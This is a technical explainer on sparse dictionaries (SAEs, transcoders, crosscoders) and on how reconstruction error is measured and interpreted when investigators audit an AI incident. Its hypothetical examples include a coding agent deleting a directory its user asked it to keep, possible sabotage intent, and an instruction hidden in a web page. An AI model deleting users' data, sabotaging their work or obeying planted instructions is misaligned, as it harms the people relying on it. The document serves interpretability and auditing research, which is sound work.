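# Reconstruction error of sparse dictionaries as a warning sign when investigating AI incidents

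## Sparse dictionaries and the part of an activation they leave out

A sparse dictionary is a tool for reading the internal state of a language model. It is a long, learned list of directions, a few of which add up to approximate the vector of numbers that the model holds at one point in its computation. Many of these directions match something a person can name, such as a language, a topic or a tone of voice, so researchers use sparse dictionaries to find out what a model was representing when it produced a particular output. Investigators can do the same after an incident, such as when a model has given dangerous advice or deleted files that its user wanted to keep. However, the approximation leaves some part of the vector unexplained on practically every token, and the size of that part varies from one text to the next.

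### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each token starts as a vector, which a stack of layers then updates. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that processes each token's vector separately. Both parts read from the token's vector and add their output to it. This vector is called the residual stream, and at any depth it is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier parts, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

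An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. It may come from the residual stream or from the output of a single attention or MLP sublayer. A residual stream activation has fewer than 5,000 entries in the open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters that Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

Reading those numbers one at a time rarely helps, because single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction that overlaps a little with the others. Sparse dictionaries rely on this hypothesis and on the assumption that only a few concepts are present on any one token. If both hold, it should be possible to find a large set of directions such that every activation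 is roughly the sum of a few of them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a sparse dictionary that researchers train to reproduce the activation it receives. Write $x$ for an activation with $n$ entries and $M$ for the size of the dictionary, which is much larger than $n$. The encoder turns the activation into a list of $M$ strengths, and the decoder turns the strengths back into a vector:

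$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}$ acts as a detector whose dot product with the activation, plus a bias, gives a raw score. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero, and the rest are the strengths. The decoder multiplies each strength $f_i$ by a direction $d_i$, which is a column of $W_{dec}$, adds up the results and adds a constant vector $b_{dec}$. A feature, which some papers call a "latent", is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its strength on a given token. The number of features active on a token is its L0.

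Training adjusts the matrices, over billions of activations, to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction penalises inaccuracy, while $S$ penalises the use of many features, or strong ones. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given training method and dictionary size, more sparsity typically reduces accuracy.

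SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Early designs used the ReLU function, which sets negative scores to zero, and took the sum of all strengths (the L1 norm) as the penalty $S$. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI instead used the TopK function, which keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token and drops the rest, so the loss needs no penalty term. The JumpReLU function of Rajamanoharan and colleagues gives each feature its own learned threshold. Scores below the threshold become zero and scores above it pass unchanged, and $S$ is L0. Take four features with raw scores of 5.0, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.8. ReLU keeps the first three, TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the first, and JumpReLU with thresholds of 1.0 keeps the first two. TopK uses the same number of features on every token, however complex the text, while the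 number varies with JumpReLU.

### Transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders

A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but researchers train it to predict a layer's output, usually an MLP's, from that layer's input. It therefore approximates a computation, whereas an SAE describes a state. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that this helps with tracing causes, because the direct influence of one transcoder feature on a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by a fixed number that can be computed from the weights. The cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing* has features that read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders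 for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, reads from and writes to several layers at once, or even two different models, so that one feature can cover a concept that persists through many layers. Standard crosscoders may fall short of this aim. *fmxcoders*, which proposes a modified design, reports that only one or two layers on average drive the strength of each feature.

Many of the measurements in the literature use Google DeepMind's open Gemma Scope suites. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) documents the first suite, which has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total for the Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) documents its successor for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

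### The error vector

The error vector is the activation minus the dictionary's reconstruction of it, $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$. Rearranged, the definition gives an identity:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i + b_{dec} + e(x)$$

In words, activation = sum of features + error vector, counting the constant $b_{dec}$ with the features. For a transcoder, the MLP's output replaces $x$ on the left. The identity holds exactly on every token, but only because the error vector is defined as whatever the features leave out. The error vector has as many entries as the activation, but they have no labels, and the model's later layers receive it along with the rest of the activation.

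The size of the unexplained part depends on the dictionary and the text. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained crosscoders on small five-layer models and explained about 87% of the variance in the activations, leaving about 13% unexplained on average. Even a modest unexplained share can considerably affect what the model does. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, then replaced the activation with its reconstruction as the model ran, a test called splicing. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

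Part of the error comes from limited width. A dictionary has a fixed number of features, and a large model probably represents more concepts than that. Gao and colleagues found that, at the same sparsity, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. A dictionary can also have fewer working features than its nominal size suggests. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were still in use. The rest were "dead", meaning that they had not become active on any of 10 million tokens. According to Engels and colleagues, the Anthropic team also found that how often a chemical element or city occurs predicts whether an SAE learns a feature for it. A concept that matters in one unusual incident is therefore unlikely to have its own feature.

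The sparsity penalty adds error even where the dictionary has the right feature. Suppose an activation contains a single feature with a direction of length one and a true strength of $a$. With the L1 penalty, the loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. The best reconstruction is therefore too weak, an effect known as shrinkage, and the missing $\lambda/2$ goes into the error vector. The L0 penalty doesn't shrink the features it keeps, but keeping a feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss and dropping it adds only $a^2$, so any feature weaker than $\sqrt{\lambda}$ ends up entirely in the error vector. Real activations mix many overlapping features and the encoder only approximates these optimal choices, but the direction of the effect is the same. Engels and colleagues measured reconstructions about 10% shorter than the original activations in the Gemma Scope SAEs,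 even though these use JumpReLU, which largely avoids L1 shrinkage.

What a dictionary leaves out also depends on its training data. Training favors a feature only if it reduces error on the training texts, so a direction that appears mainly in other kinds of text may never get one. Lieberum and colleagues trained the main Gemma Scope SAEs on text of the kind used to pretrain the model, and left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a sequence. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens. The transcript of an AI agent at work differs from both, since it contains template markers, program code and pages of tool output. Published error figures reveal little about this problem because developers usually compute them on the same sort of text as the training data. The figures for both Gemma Scope suites also exclude the special tokens.

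Finally, some of what an activation contains may not be a sparse sum of directions. When Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the error of ever larger SAEs, the fit improved substantially once they included a floor that more features would not remove. They suggested unstructured noise as one possible source. Engels and colleagues point to earlier findings that models arrange some concepts in a circle, which a single direction with a single strength cannot capture. They also split the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a "nonlinear" part that it cannot. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew from about 16,000 to a million features at similar sparsity. SAEs trained on the nonlinear part left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for SAEs trained on the predictable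 part. This gap is modest, and the nonlinear part did shrink with width in some other layers, so a permanent floor is a plausible but unproven extrapolation.

They also found that the tokens a small SAE reconstructs badly are mostly the same ones a large SAE reconstructs badly. This matters for incident investigations because a bigger dictionary reduces the error overall, but the same passages tend to remain the hardest to reconstruct. A small error also doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is useful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reproduce every activation perfectly with one feature per token, and a researcher would learn nothing from it.

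### Using a dictionary after an incident

Suppose a coding agent has deleted a directory that its user asked it to keep. The investigator begins with the incident input, the exact text on which the model misbehaved, including tool outputs and template tokens (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's). Rerunning the model on this text reproduces the activations if the text matches token for token, because a change early in the transcript can alter every activation after it. The investigator then records the activations at one or more layers and passes them through the dictionary to get a list of active features for each token. With 100 active features per token, a transcript of 10,000 tokens produces a million entries. The investigator therefore has to select which entries to examine, and the tokens just before the harmful command are a natural place to start.

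*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two main sources of feature labels, the texts on which a feature is strongest and the output words that its direction promotes. In one example, a feature is active on a passage about cooking starch and promotes words such as "food" and "foods", so the two methods agree. In practice, a language model often writes the label from the example texts, and these labels can be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated grader still gave the explanation "stop" a high score. An investigator who trusts such a label may miss a relevant feature or settle on an irrelevant one.

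A label on an active feature is at most a lead, since a feature can be active without affecting the output. To trace effects, Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another and the output on one prompt, with error nodes representing the error vectors. They gave an 18-layer model a prompt that introduced the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and broke off after the first letter of its acronym, and the model continued with "DAG". In the graph, features for the three remaining words fed into features that promote their initials. These graphs don't explain why attention moved information from one token to another, and they can show the wrong mechanism even when the output is right. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model with a known mechanism, where cross-layer transcoders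 replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps that produces the same behaviour.

An investigator can check a suspect feature by steering, which means setting the feature to zero or to a higher strength and letting the model continue. If turning the feature off stops the agent from deleting the directory, and turning it up makes the agent delete things in harmless sessions, there is a strong case that the feature contributed to the deletion. Ameisen and colleagues ran interventions like these against their graphs and found the results generally consistent in kind, with some deviations. The open software package *circuit-tracer* supports both tracing and intervention. The announcement of the newer suite, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), lists debugging emergent behaviours and auditing AI agents among its intended uses.

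A search for the responsible feature gives a null result if no active feature has a relevant label, or if steering the features with relevant labels doesn't change the behaviour. This may mean that the suspected cause, such as an intention to sabotage the user's work, was absent. It may equally mean that the cause lay in the error vector, where a search through features cannot find it. McDougall and colleagues include among their open problems how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice. An investigator has to answer a narrower question, which is how much of the activation the dictionary captured on one particular input and whether the behaviour depended on the rest.

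## Measuring reconstruction error on one input

Measuring how much of an activation the dictionary captured takes one rerun of the model and some simple arithmetic. The two easiest mistakes are rerunning slightly different text and averaging the results too early.

### Replaying the transcript

The investigator should start from the exact tokens the model received, because splitting the readable transcript into tokens again can give a different result. Many tokenizers, for example, automatically add a start-of-sequence token, so a transcript that already contains one may end up with two. If the logs hold only readable text, the investigator has to rebuild the template markers and can't be certain that the tokens match the originals.

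The model then processes the whole list of tokens in one pass, including those it originally wrote, without generating new ones. An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the list can end with the harmful command. During the pass, the investigator saves every token's activation at the point in the model that the dictionary was built for. For a transcoder, the investigator saves both the MLP's input and its output. The model uses the activation on one token to predict the next, so the search starts just before the harmful command. If the original system logged the probability of each token the model wrote, similar probabilities in the replay suggest that the investigator has the right model version and text.

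The investigator stores one row per token, with the token's reconstruction error and number of active features. Even 10,000 tokens make a small file, so there is no practical reason to keep only an average.

### Error on a single token

Write $x_t$ for the activation on token $t$, $\hat{x}_t$ for its reconstruction and $\mu$ for the mean activation over a large body of ordinary text. The squared error, the normalized error and the cosine similarity are:

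$$SE_t = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2$$

$$NE_t = \frac{\lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x_t - \mu \rVert_2^2}$$

$$\cos_t = \frac{x_t \cdot \hat{x}_t}{\lVert x_t \rVert_2 \, \lVert \hat{x}_t \rVert_2}$$

The squared error depends on the scale of the activation. Lieberum and colleagues note that activation lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so a squared error of 15 may be tiny at one layer and huge at another.

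The normalized error removes the scale. A value of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the reconstruction is no better than the mean activation. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out that averages over a dataset can exceed 1, and single tokens easily do. For an activation close to the mean, at a squared distance of 20, a squared error of 25 gives a normalized error of 1.25. Because a high value can come from a small denominator, the squared error is worth reporting alongside it.

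Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length. A reconstruction that points in the same direction as the activation but is half as long has a cosine of 1, although its squared error is a quarter of the activation's squared length. Cosine similarity also measures direction from zero instead of from the mean activation. If all activations at a layer share a large common component, any reconstruction that includes this component scores well, even if it misses everything specific to the token.

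None of these measures shows what the error vector contains. When the normalized error is 0.4, the vector may be mostly noise, or it may contain the concept that led to the incident.

### Pooled and averaged error

The error figures that developers publish describe whole datasets. They use them to compare dictionaries, and variance is a property of a set of activations, so a single token has none. The usual formula for the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) averages the squared errors and the squared distances separately over $N$ tokens and then divides:

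$$FVU = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \lVert x_t - \mu \rVert_2^2}$$

Lieberum and colleagues computed theirs on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, which is about two million tokens before masking. Such a pooled ratio equals a weighted average of the normalized errors, in which each token's weight is its squared distance from the mean. Tokens far from the mean can therefore dominate it, as an example with three tokens shows:

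| Token | Squared distance from mean | Squared error | Normalized error | Weight in pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token | 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 1.0% |
| Template token | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.40 | 98.8% |
| Quiet token | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.2% |

The pooled ratio is 4,023 / 10,120, or 0.40, which is almost exactly the template token's own error. For the other two tokens alone, it is 23 / 120, or 0.19. That figure is still much closer to the ordinary token's error than to the quiet token's 0.40, which has little weight in it. The mean of the three normalized errors weights all tokens equally, but at 0.32 it doesn't describe any of them either.

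The pooled ratio can also understate the error on other tokens. If the dictionary reconstructed the template token with a squared error of only 100, the pooled ratio would be 0.012. An investigator would see almost 99% of the variance explained, even though the dictionary still misses 15% on the ordinary token and 40% on the quiet one.

Both distortions occur in practice, because language models give a few tokens activations of extreme length. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the Qwen Scope SAEs, a public set for the model Qwen3-8B-Base. At layer 7, the FVU of one SAE was 1.02 on all tokens and 0.24 after they removed the 0.8% with the longest activations. At layer 18, the same step raised the FVU from 0.23 to 0.33. FVU also depends on the length of the test passages. For an SAE on the small model Pythia-160M, it was 0.024 on passages of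 128 tokens and 0.119 on passages of 2,049 tokens, probably because long activations often occur at the start of a passage, where this SAE reconstructs them well, and the start makes up a larger share of a short passage.

Delisle and Tan also measured the error separately for the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. In the Qwen-2.5-7B activations they studied, this direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance, and their SAEs reproduce it almost perfectly. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. An investigator can remove this direction from both the error vector and the activation's difference from the mean before computing the normalized error.

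Keeping the values per token solves only part of this problem, since extreme tokens can also distort the mean $\mu$. When Delisle and Tan evaluated a Qwen-2.5-7B SAE only on tokens with activations of ordinary length, it still left 1.4% of the total variance unexplained, compared with 28% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The extreme tokens had probably pulled the mean far from the ordinary ones. In the example, suppose this raises the ordinary token's squared distance to $\mu$ from 100 to 2,000. Its squared error is still 15, but its normalized error drops from 0.15 to 0.0075. It is safer to compute $\mu$ without the extreme tokens and to use the same $\mu$ for the incident input and any reference set.

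Two figures with the same name may not be comparable, because their formulas can differ. StefanHex, a contributor to an online forum, pointed out that the evaluation suite SAEBench divided on each token before averaging, which gives the equivalent of 0.32 in the example instead of 0.40. He described the two formulas as alternative definitions and did not consider either a bug. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error in place of its squared length, so a reconstruction that misses by the same vector on every token gets a perfect score. An investigator who reports a summary figure should therefore give the formula and list the excluded tokens. Reporting separate figures for different kinds of token is better still. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), a study of image models, reports the FVU for all tokens and for the extreme ones separately, and the two differ by a factor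 of 39 for one model.

### The number of active features

The error of a JumpReLU SAE is hard to interpret without L0, the number of active features, because any number of features can pass their thresholds. An unusual token may activate many more features than an ordinary one, and more features usually mean a smaller error. In Delisle and Tan's tests of two Gemma Scope SAEs of equal width at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the one with 42 active features per token left 24% of the variance unexplained, and the one with 82 left 21%. If the tokens of a tool output have the usual normalized error but twice the usual L0, their error would probably have been larger with the usual number of features.

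L0 and error can also rise together when many features each match an unfamiliar activation slightly but their sum still misses much of it. If the error rises while L0 falls, few features have passed their thresholds and the reconstruction is close to the constant vector $b_{dec}$. In a TopK SAE, L0 is fixed, so difficulty in reconstructing an activation can show up only in the error. Two dictionaries can therefore respond differently to the same passage, one with a higher L0 and the other with a higher error.

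L0 varies somewhat even on ordinary text. One Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 9B is labeled with an L0 of 100, but Delisle and Tan measured an average of 114 on Wikipedia text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE fails to separate the model's underlying features if its developers set the average L0 incorrectly.

### Splicing

Splicing measures how much the error affects the output. The investigator compares the model's predictions on the same tokens with and without the reconstructions in place. For each token $t$, let $p_t$ be the original model's probabilities for the next token, $q_t$ the probabilities after splicing and $y_{t+1}$ the token that actually follows. The rise in next-token loss and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence are:

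$$\Delta L_t = \log p_t(y_{t+1}) - \log q_t(y_{t+1})$$

$$KL_t = \sum_v p_t(v) \log \frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that both measures need another pass through the rest of the model. The squared error needs only the activation and the dictionary.

Suppose a coding agent gives a probability of 0.9 to a delete command and 0.1 to a command that lists files, and splicing changes both to 0.5. The loss rises by 0.59 if the transcript continues with the delete command, but falls by 1.61 if it continues with the list command, because the spliced model gave that command more probability. The KL divergence is 0.37 in both cases because it is the average change in loss, weighted by the original model's probabilities: 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37.

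The two measures therefore tend to give similar results on text the model wrote, but can differ on user messages or tool output. Lieberum and colleagues found that splicing in an SAE from the base model sometimes lowered the average loss on users' prompts to a chat model. They explain that chat models aren't trained to predict what users will write, so the original predictions on those prompts were not especially good. A lower loss on such text is therefore not evidence that the reconstruction is accurate.

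KL divergence is the better general measure after an incident, since the investigator wants to know whether the model still behaves as it did. However, it can miss changes in rare outputs. If splicing lowers the probability of a harmful command from 1% to 0.01%, the KL divergence is only about 0.04, while the loss on that token rises by 4.6. It therefore makes sense to record the KL divergence on every token and the probability of the harmful token before and after splicing.

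The result also depends on the order of the two distributions. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) puts the original distribution first, as in the formula above, while *C²R* (2026) puts the spliced one first. For the coding agent, putting the spliced distribution first gives 0.51 instead of 0.37.

When the investigator splices in reconstructions at every position, the effect on one token reflects the errors on that token and all earlier ones, because attention carries information forward. Splicing at a single position and observing the later tokens isolates the effect of one error vector. A few tokens can account for most of the mean KL, so *sae reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* plots the distribution of KL values and gives its 99.9th percentile. The investigator can't tell from a large KL value alone whether the reconstruction does more harm than random noise of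 the same size.

### When reconstruction and effect disagree

The same relative error can affect the model more at one site than at another. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs for the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs for attention or MLP outputs, although the FVU was roughly the same at all three sites. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in the Gemma 3 models. This is probably because each sublayer adds only a small part to the residual stream. Suppose the squared length of an attention output is 2% of the residual stream's. If an SAE's error is 20% of the attention output's squared length, it is only 0.4% of the residual stream's. A 20% error on the residual stream is fifty times as large.

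*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), a study of pruned models, reports results for SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The residual stream SAE explained more of the variance than the attention SAE (87% against 80%), but its KL divergence was about nineteen times as high (0.114 against 0.006).

The same study also reports a normalized KL score, which compares the effect of splicing with the effect of setting the activation to zero:

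$$KL\ score = 1 - \frac{KL(\text{original}, \text{spliced})}{KL(\text{original}, \text{zeroed})}$$

The residual stream SAE scores higher on this measure, at 0.989 against 0.852. Setting the whole residual stream to zero destroys the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison, whereas setting one attention output to zero changes little. The score is therefore a poor guide to the effect on an incident, and the KL divergence itself is a better measure for the investigator.

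Total error and model loss can also rank SAEs differently at a single site. Delisle and Tan trained one SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on activations rescaled so that no direction dominated. Its total error was 2.4 times that of the standard SAE, but the model's loss with its reconstructions was lower (2.465 against 2.505). It reproduced the dominant direction less accurately and everything else more accurately, which apparently improved the model's predictions overall.

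### Common mistakes

Before trusting a figure for the incident input, the investigator should run the same code on ordinary text and compare the results with published ones. For the Gemma Scope SAE with 82 active features, an FVU of about 0.21 would agree with Delisle and Tan's measurement. An FVU of 0.9, or an L0 in the thousands, suggests a mistake in the setup.

It is easy to apply an SAE to activations from the wrong layer or the wrong model. Residual stream activations have the same number of entries at every layer, and in both a base model and its chat version, so the code still runs. Lieberum and colleagues count layers from zero, so their layer 12 is the thirteenth. They also trained SAEs at three sites in each layer: the outputs of the attention heads before the last linear step, the MLP output after a normalization step, and the residual stream after the MLP. McDougall and colleagues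 fine-tuned separate SAEs for the chat versions of the Gemma 3 models, so the investigator has to pick the one that matches the deployed model.

Missing rescaling is another common cause of strange figures. Developers often divide activations by a constant $C$ during training, so that the average squared length is 1. If the released dictionary expects this, the investigator has to divide each activation by $C$ and multiply the reconstruction by $C$. Without the division, the scores in a JumpReLU SAE are roughly $C$ times too large for its thresholds, so far too many features become active when $C$ is large. Both Gemma Scope suites have this constant built into the published weights, but other dictionaries need more preparation. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs require the user to subtract the mean of each activation's entries and then normalize its length. The error should also be in the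 same units as the published figure, since an FVU for normalized activations can differ greatly from one for the original activations.

Evaluation code may also leave out tokens without warning. *SAEBench* (2025) masks start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens in all its evaluations because some developers don't train their SAEs on them. This is reasonable for comparing SAEs, but an investigator who reuses such code may lose tokens that matter. If the mask covers all of the tokenizer's special tokens, it may also remove the markers between turns. Comparing the number of stored rows with the number of tokens in the transcript shows whether any are missing.

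Numerical precision can also matter. Lieberum and colleagues found that running the model and the SAEs in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, instead of the 32-bit format used in training had a negligible effect on average loss. But rounding is more likely to distort small differences on a single input. Many of the loss values in the study of pruned models are multiples of 1/64, the step size of bfloat16 for numbers between 2 and 4, which suggests the code had rounded them. For two of the attention SAEs, the reported rise in loss is zero, although the KL divergence was 0.008. The investigator should run the model at the precision used during the incident, then convert the activations and output scores to 32-bit before computing any error.

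## Deciding whether an error is abnormally high

To decide whether an error is abnormally high, the investigator has to compare it with the usual error on similar tokens. A published average is not enough, because errors vary widely and some kinds of token have a high error in every transcript. A normalized error of 0.45 on the token before a harmful command may therefore be normal for that kind of token, even if the published average is 0.2. Finding the usual error requires a reference set, a collection of ordinary inputs on which the model behaved normally, processed with the same model, dictionary and code as the incident input.

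### Building a matched reference set

The reference tokens should match the incident token in layer, token type, position and text type. Using the same dictionary for both ensures that the layer matches. The closest match for token type is the identical token, such as the same closing brace or template marker. If that token is rare, others of its class will do, such as other punctuation marks in code. Position matters because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, which is why Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of every passage. An investigator can sort tokens into position ranges, such as 200 to 999 and 1,000 to 3,999, and compare only within a range. Text type means the kind of passage, such as a user's message, program code or a directory listing.

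The best source of comparison data is usually the same system's logs from sessions without an incident, since they share its system prompt, template and tools. Without such logs, the investigator can run the system on similar but harmless tasks. Tokens from one session resemble each other, so 2,000 tokens from 200 sessions are much better than 2,000 tokens from two.

Each matching condition shrinks the comparison set, so the investigator often has to relax one. Engels and colleagues found that in the first few layers of Gemma 2 9B, token identity predicts the size of the error better than a linear function of the activation does, but in later layers it does much worse. This suggests matching the exact token in early layers and giving priority to matching the surrounding text in later ones.

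The reference set can also match the incident too closely. If the investigator suspects that an instruction hidden in a web page triggered the incident, the reference set should contain other web pages, but none with that instruction. If the set includes the instruction, its error will look normal.

### Reading an error as a percentile

The percentile of an incident token is the share of reference tokens with a lower error. With $N$ reference tokens, a cautious estimate of the share with an error at least as high is:

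$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference tokens with } NE \geq NE_t}{1 + N}$$

The percentile is then $100 \times (1 - p)$. Because of the added ones, $p$ can never be zero, so a small reference set can't produce an extreme percentile. With 499 reference tokens, the highest possible percentile is 99.8. Reaching the 99.9th percentile requires at least 999.

These invented figures illustrate the effect an unmatched set can have. In the incident input, a closing brace in a tool's output has a normalized error of 0.45, and a word in the user's message has a normalized error of 0.30.

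| Reference set | Median error | 99th percentile of error | Brace (0.45) | Word (0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens of ordinary web text | 0.18 | 0.42 | Above 99th | 88th |
| Closing braces in tool output | 0.44 | 0.61 | 54th | Not comparable |
| Words in user messages | 0.14 | 0.27 | Not comparable | Above 99th |

The brace's error looks anomalous compared with web text, but it is typical of closing braces in tool output, so the first comparison gave a false alarm. That comparison also missed the word, whose error is anomalous compared with its matched set. Web text includes names, numbers and markup that are hard to reconstruct, which made the word's error look unremarkable.

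Long transcripts produce false alarms even when the reference sets are perfectly matched. Among 10,000 tokens, about 100 will lie above the 99th percentile of their own reference sets by chance. Even if the investigator looks only at the 20 tokens before the harmful command, the probability that at least one exceeds that threshold by chance is about 18%, assuming that the tokens are independent. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, which makes a run of high errors hard to interpret. It is better to compute a single figure for the stretch, such as the mean normalized error over those 20 tokens, and find its percentile among the same figures computed before ordinary commands in other sessions. The investigator should choose the stretch and the figure before anyone looks at the errors.

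### Why some tokens always have a high error

Engels and colleagues give the clearest evidence that the size of the error depends on what the activation contains. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a public collection of varied text, through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Dropping the first 200 positions of each passage left about 247,000 activations. On 150,000 of these they fitted a linear probe, a single direction whose dot product with the activation estimates the squared length of the error vector. On the remaining 97,000, the probe explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in error size for most of the SAEs. It explained less in the first few layers, and the share fell steeply in the last few.

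Engels and colleagues tried predicting the reconstruction error from the identity of the token, the number of active features, the length of the activation and the model's loss on the token. Outside the first layers, these all did much worse than the full activation, so a high error isn't just a by-product of a long activation or a surprising word.

They explain the result by supposing that much of the error vector is a sum of features that the dictionary hasn't learned. For example, say the dictionary lacks two features with unit-length directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, which are at right angles to each other and to everything else in the activation. When present, the features have strengths of 3 and 4, so a token with both has a squared error of 9 + 16 = 25. The probe $3d_1 + 4d_2$ has a dot product of 25 with that activation and 9 with an activation that contains only the first feature, which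 matches the squared error exactly in both cases. In practice, feature strengths vary and directions overlap, so probes are only approximately right.

A token that contains a common feature the dictionary hasn't learned will have a high error every time it occurs, even if it is familiar to the model. Switching to a larger dictionary doesn't help much to distinguish these tokens from novel ones, because it tends to have high errors on the same tokens. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a smaller SAE's squared errors by one constant predicted a larger SAE's errors well, although less well as the difference in size grew. High errors from two dictionaries on the same token are therefore not independent evidence that something unusual happened there.

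### Linear and nonlinear error

The direction of the error vector is harder to predict than its length. Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix $B$ that maps the activation to an estimate of the whole error vector. This matrix defines the linear and nonlinear parts:

$$e(x) = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{e(x) - Bx}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance of the error vector, with lower shares in wider dictionaries and in those with more active features. Its cosine similarity with the activation was about 0.5, so it isn't only a correction for reconstructions that are too short, which would point almost exactly along the activation.

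As middle-layer dictionaries grow, the nonlinear part of the error stays roughly constant, both on average and on individual tokens. Engels and colleagues infer that the linear part consists largely of features not yet learned, while the nonlinear part consists largely of distortions that the SAE itself introduces, such as wrong feature strengths. To test this, they built artificial activations out of known features and added noise either to the activations or to their reconstructions. The split recovered the amounts of the two kinds of noise well, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90, but it failed when they built the activations from random directions. They also tried a slower method of choosing feature strengths. It lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the encoder's poor choice of strengths can't fully explain that part.

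Whatever its origin, the nonlinear part of the error affects the model's accuracy. When Engels and colleagues added only one part of the error back to the reconstruction during a splicing test, each part recovered a share of the lost accuracy roughly in proportion to its size.

As a second check on the percentile, an investigator can fit the probe on ordinary text and then apply it to the incident token. If the probe predicts a squared error of 41 and the observed value is 45, the dictionary's error is about as large as usual for activations like this one. An observed value of 120 would point to something that the ordinary text didn't contain. A close match is weaker evidence that the content is ordinary, because unusual content can also lie along the directions that the probe weights heavily, which raises the prediction too. Engels and colleagues fitted and tested their probes on the same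 kind of text, so the probes' accuracy on unfamiliar inputs is unknown. Fitting also takes many more tokens than an activation has entries, so it usually requires a broader set of text than the matched one.

### Reconstruction error as a detector of unfamiliar input

An investigator who finds a high error in a matched comparison may conclude that the input was unlike anything in the training data. Recognising such inputs is called out-of-distribution detection. Researchers usually evaluate detectors by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

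Ordinary autoencoders, which compress an input and then rebuild it, have a long and mixed record at this task. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained one on images of handwritten digits. It also accurately reconstructed blank images, characters from other alphabets and fragments of digits, a problem they named "outlier reconstruction". It hadn't learned to copy everything, since it failed on a picture of a shirt. Training lowers the error on the training data, but nothing in it raises the error on other inputs. In a probability model, by contrast, making some inputs more likely makes others less likely, because the probabilities have to sum to one.

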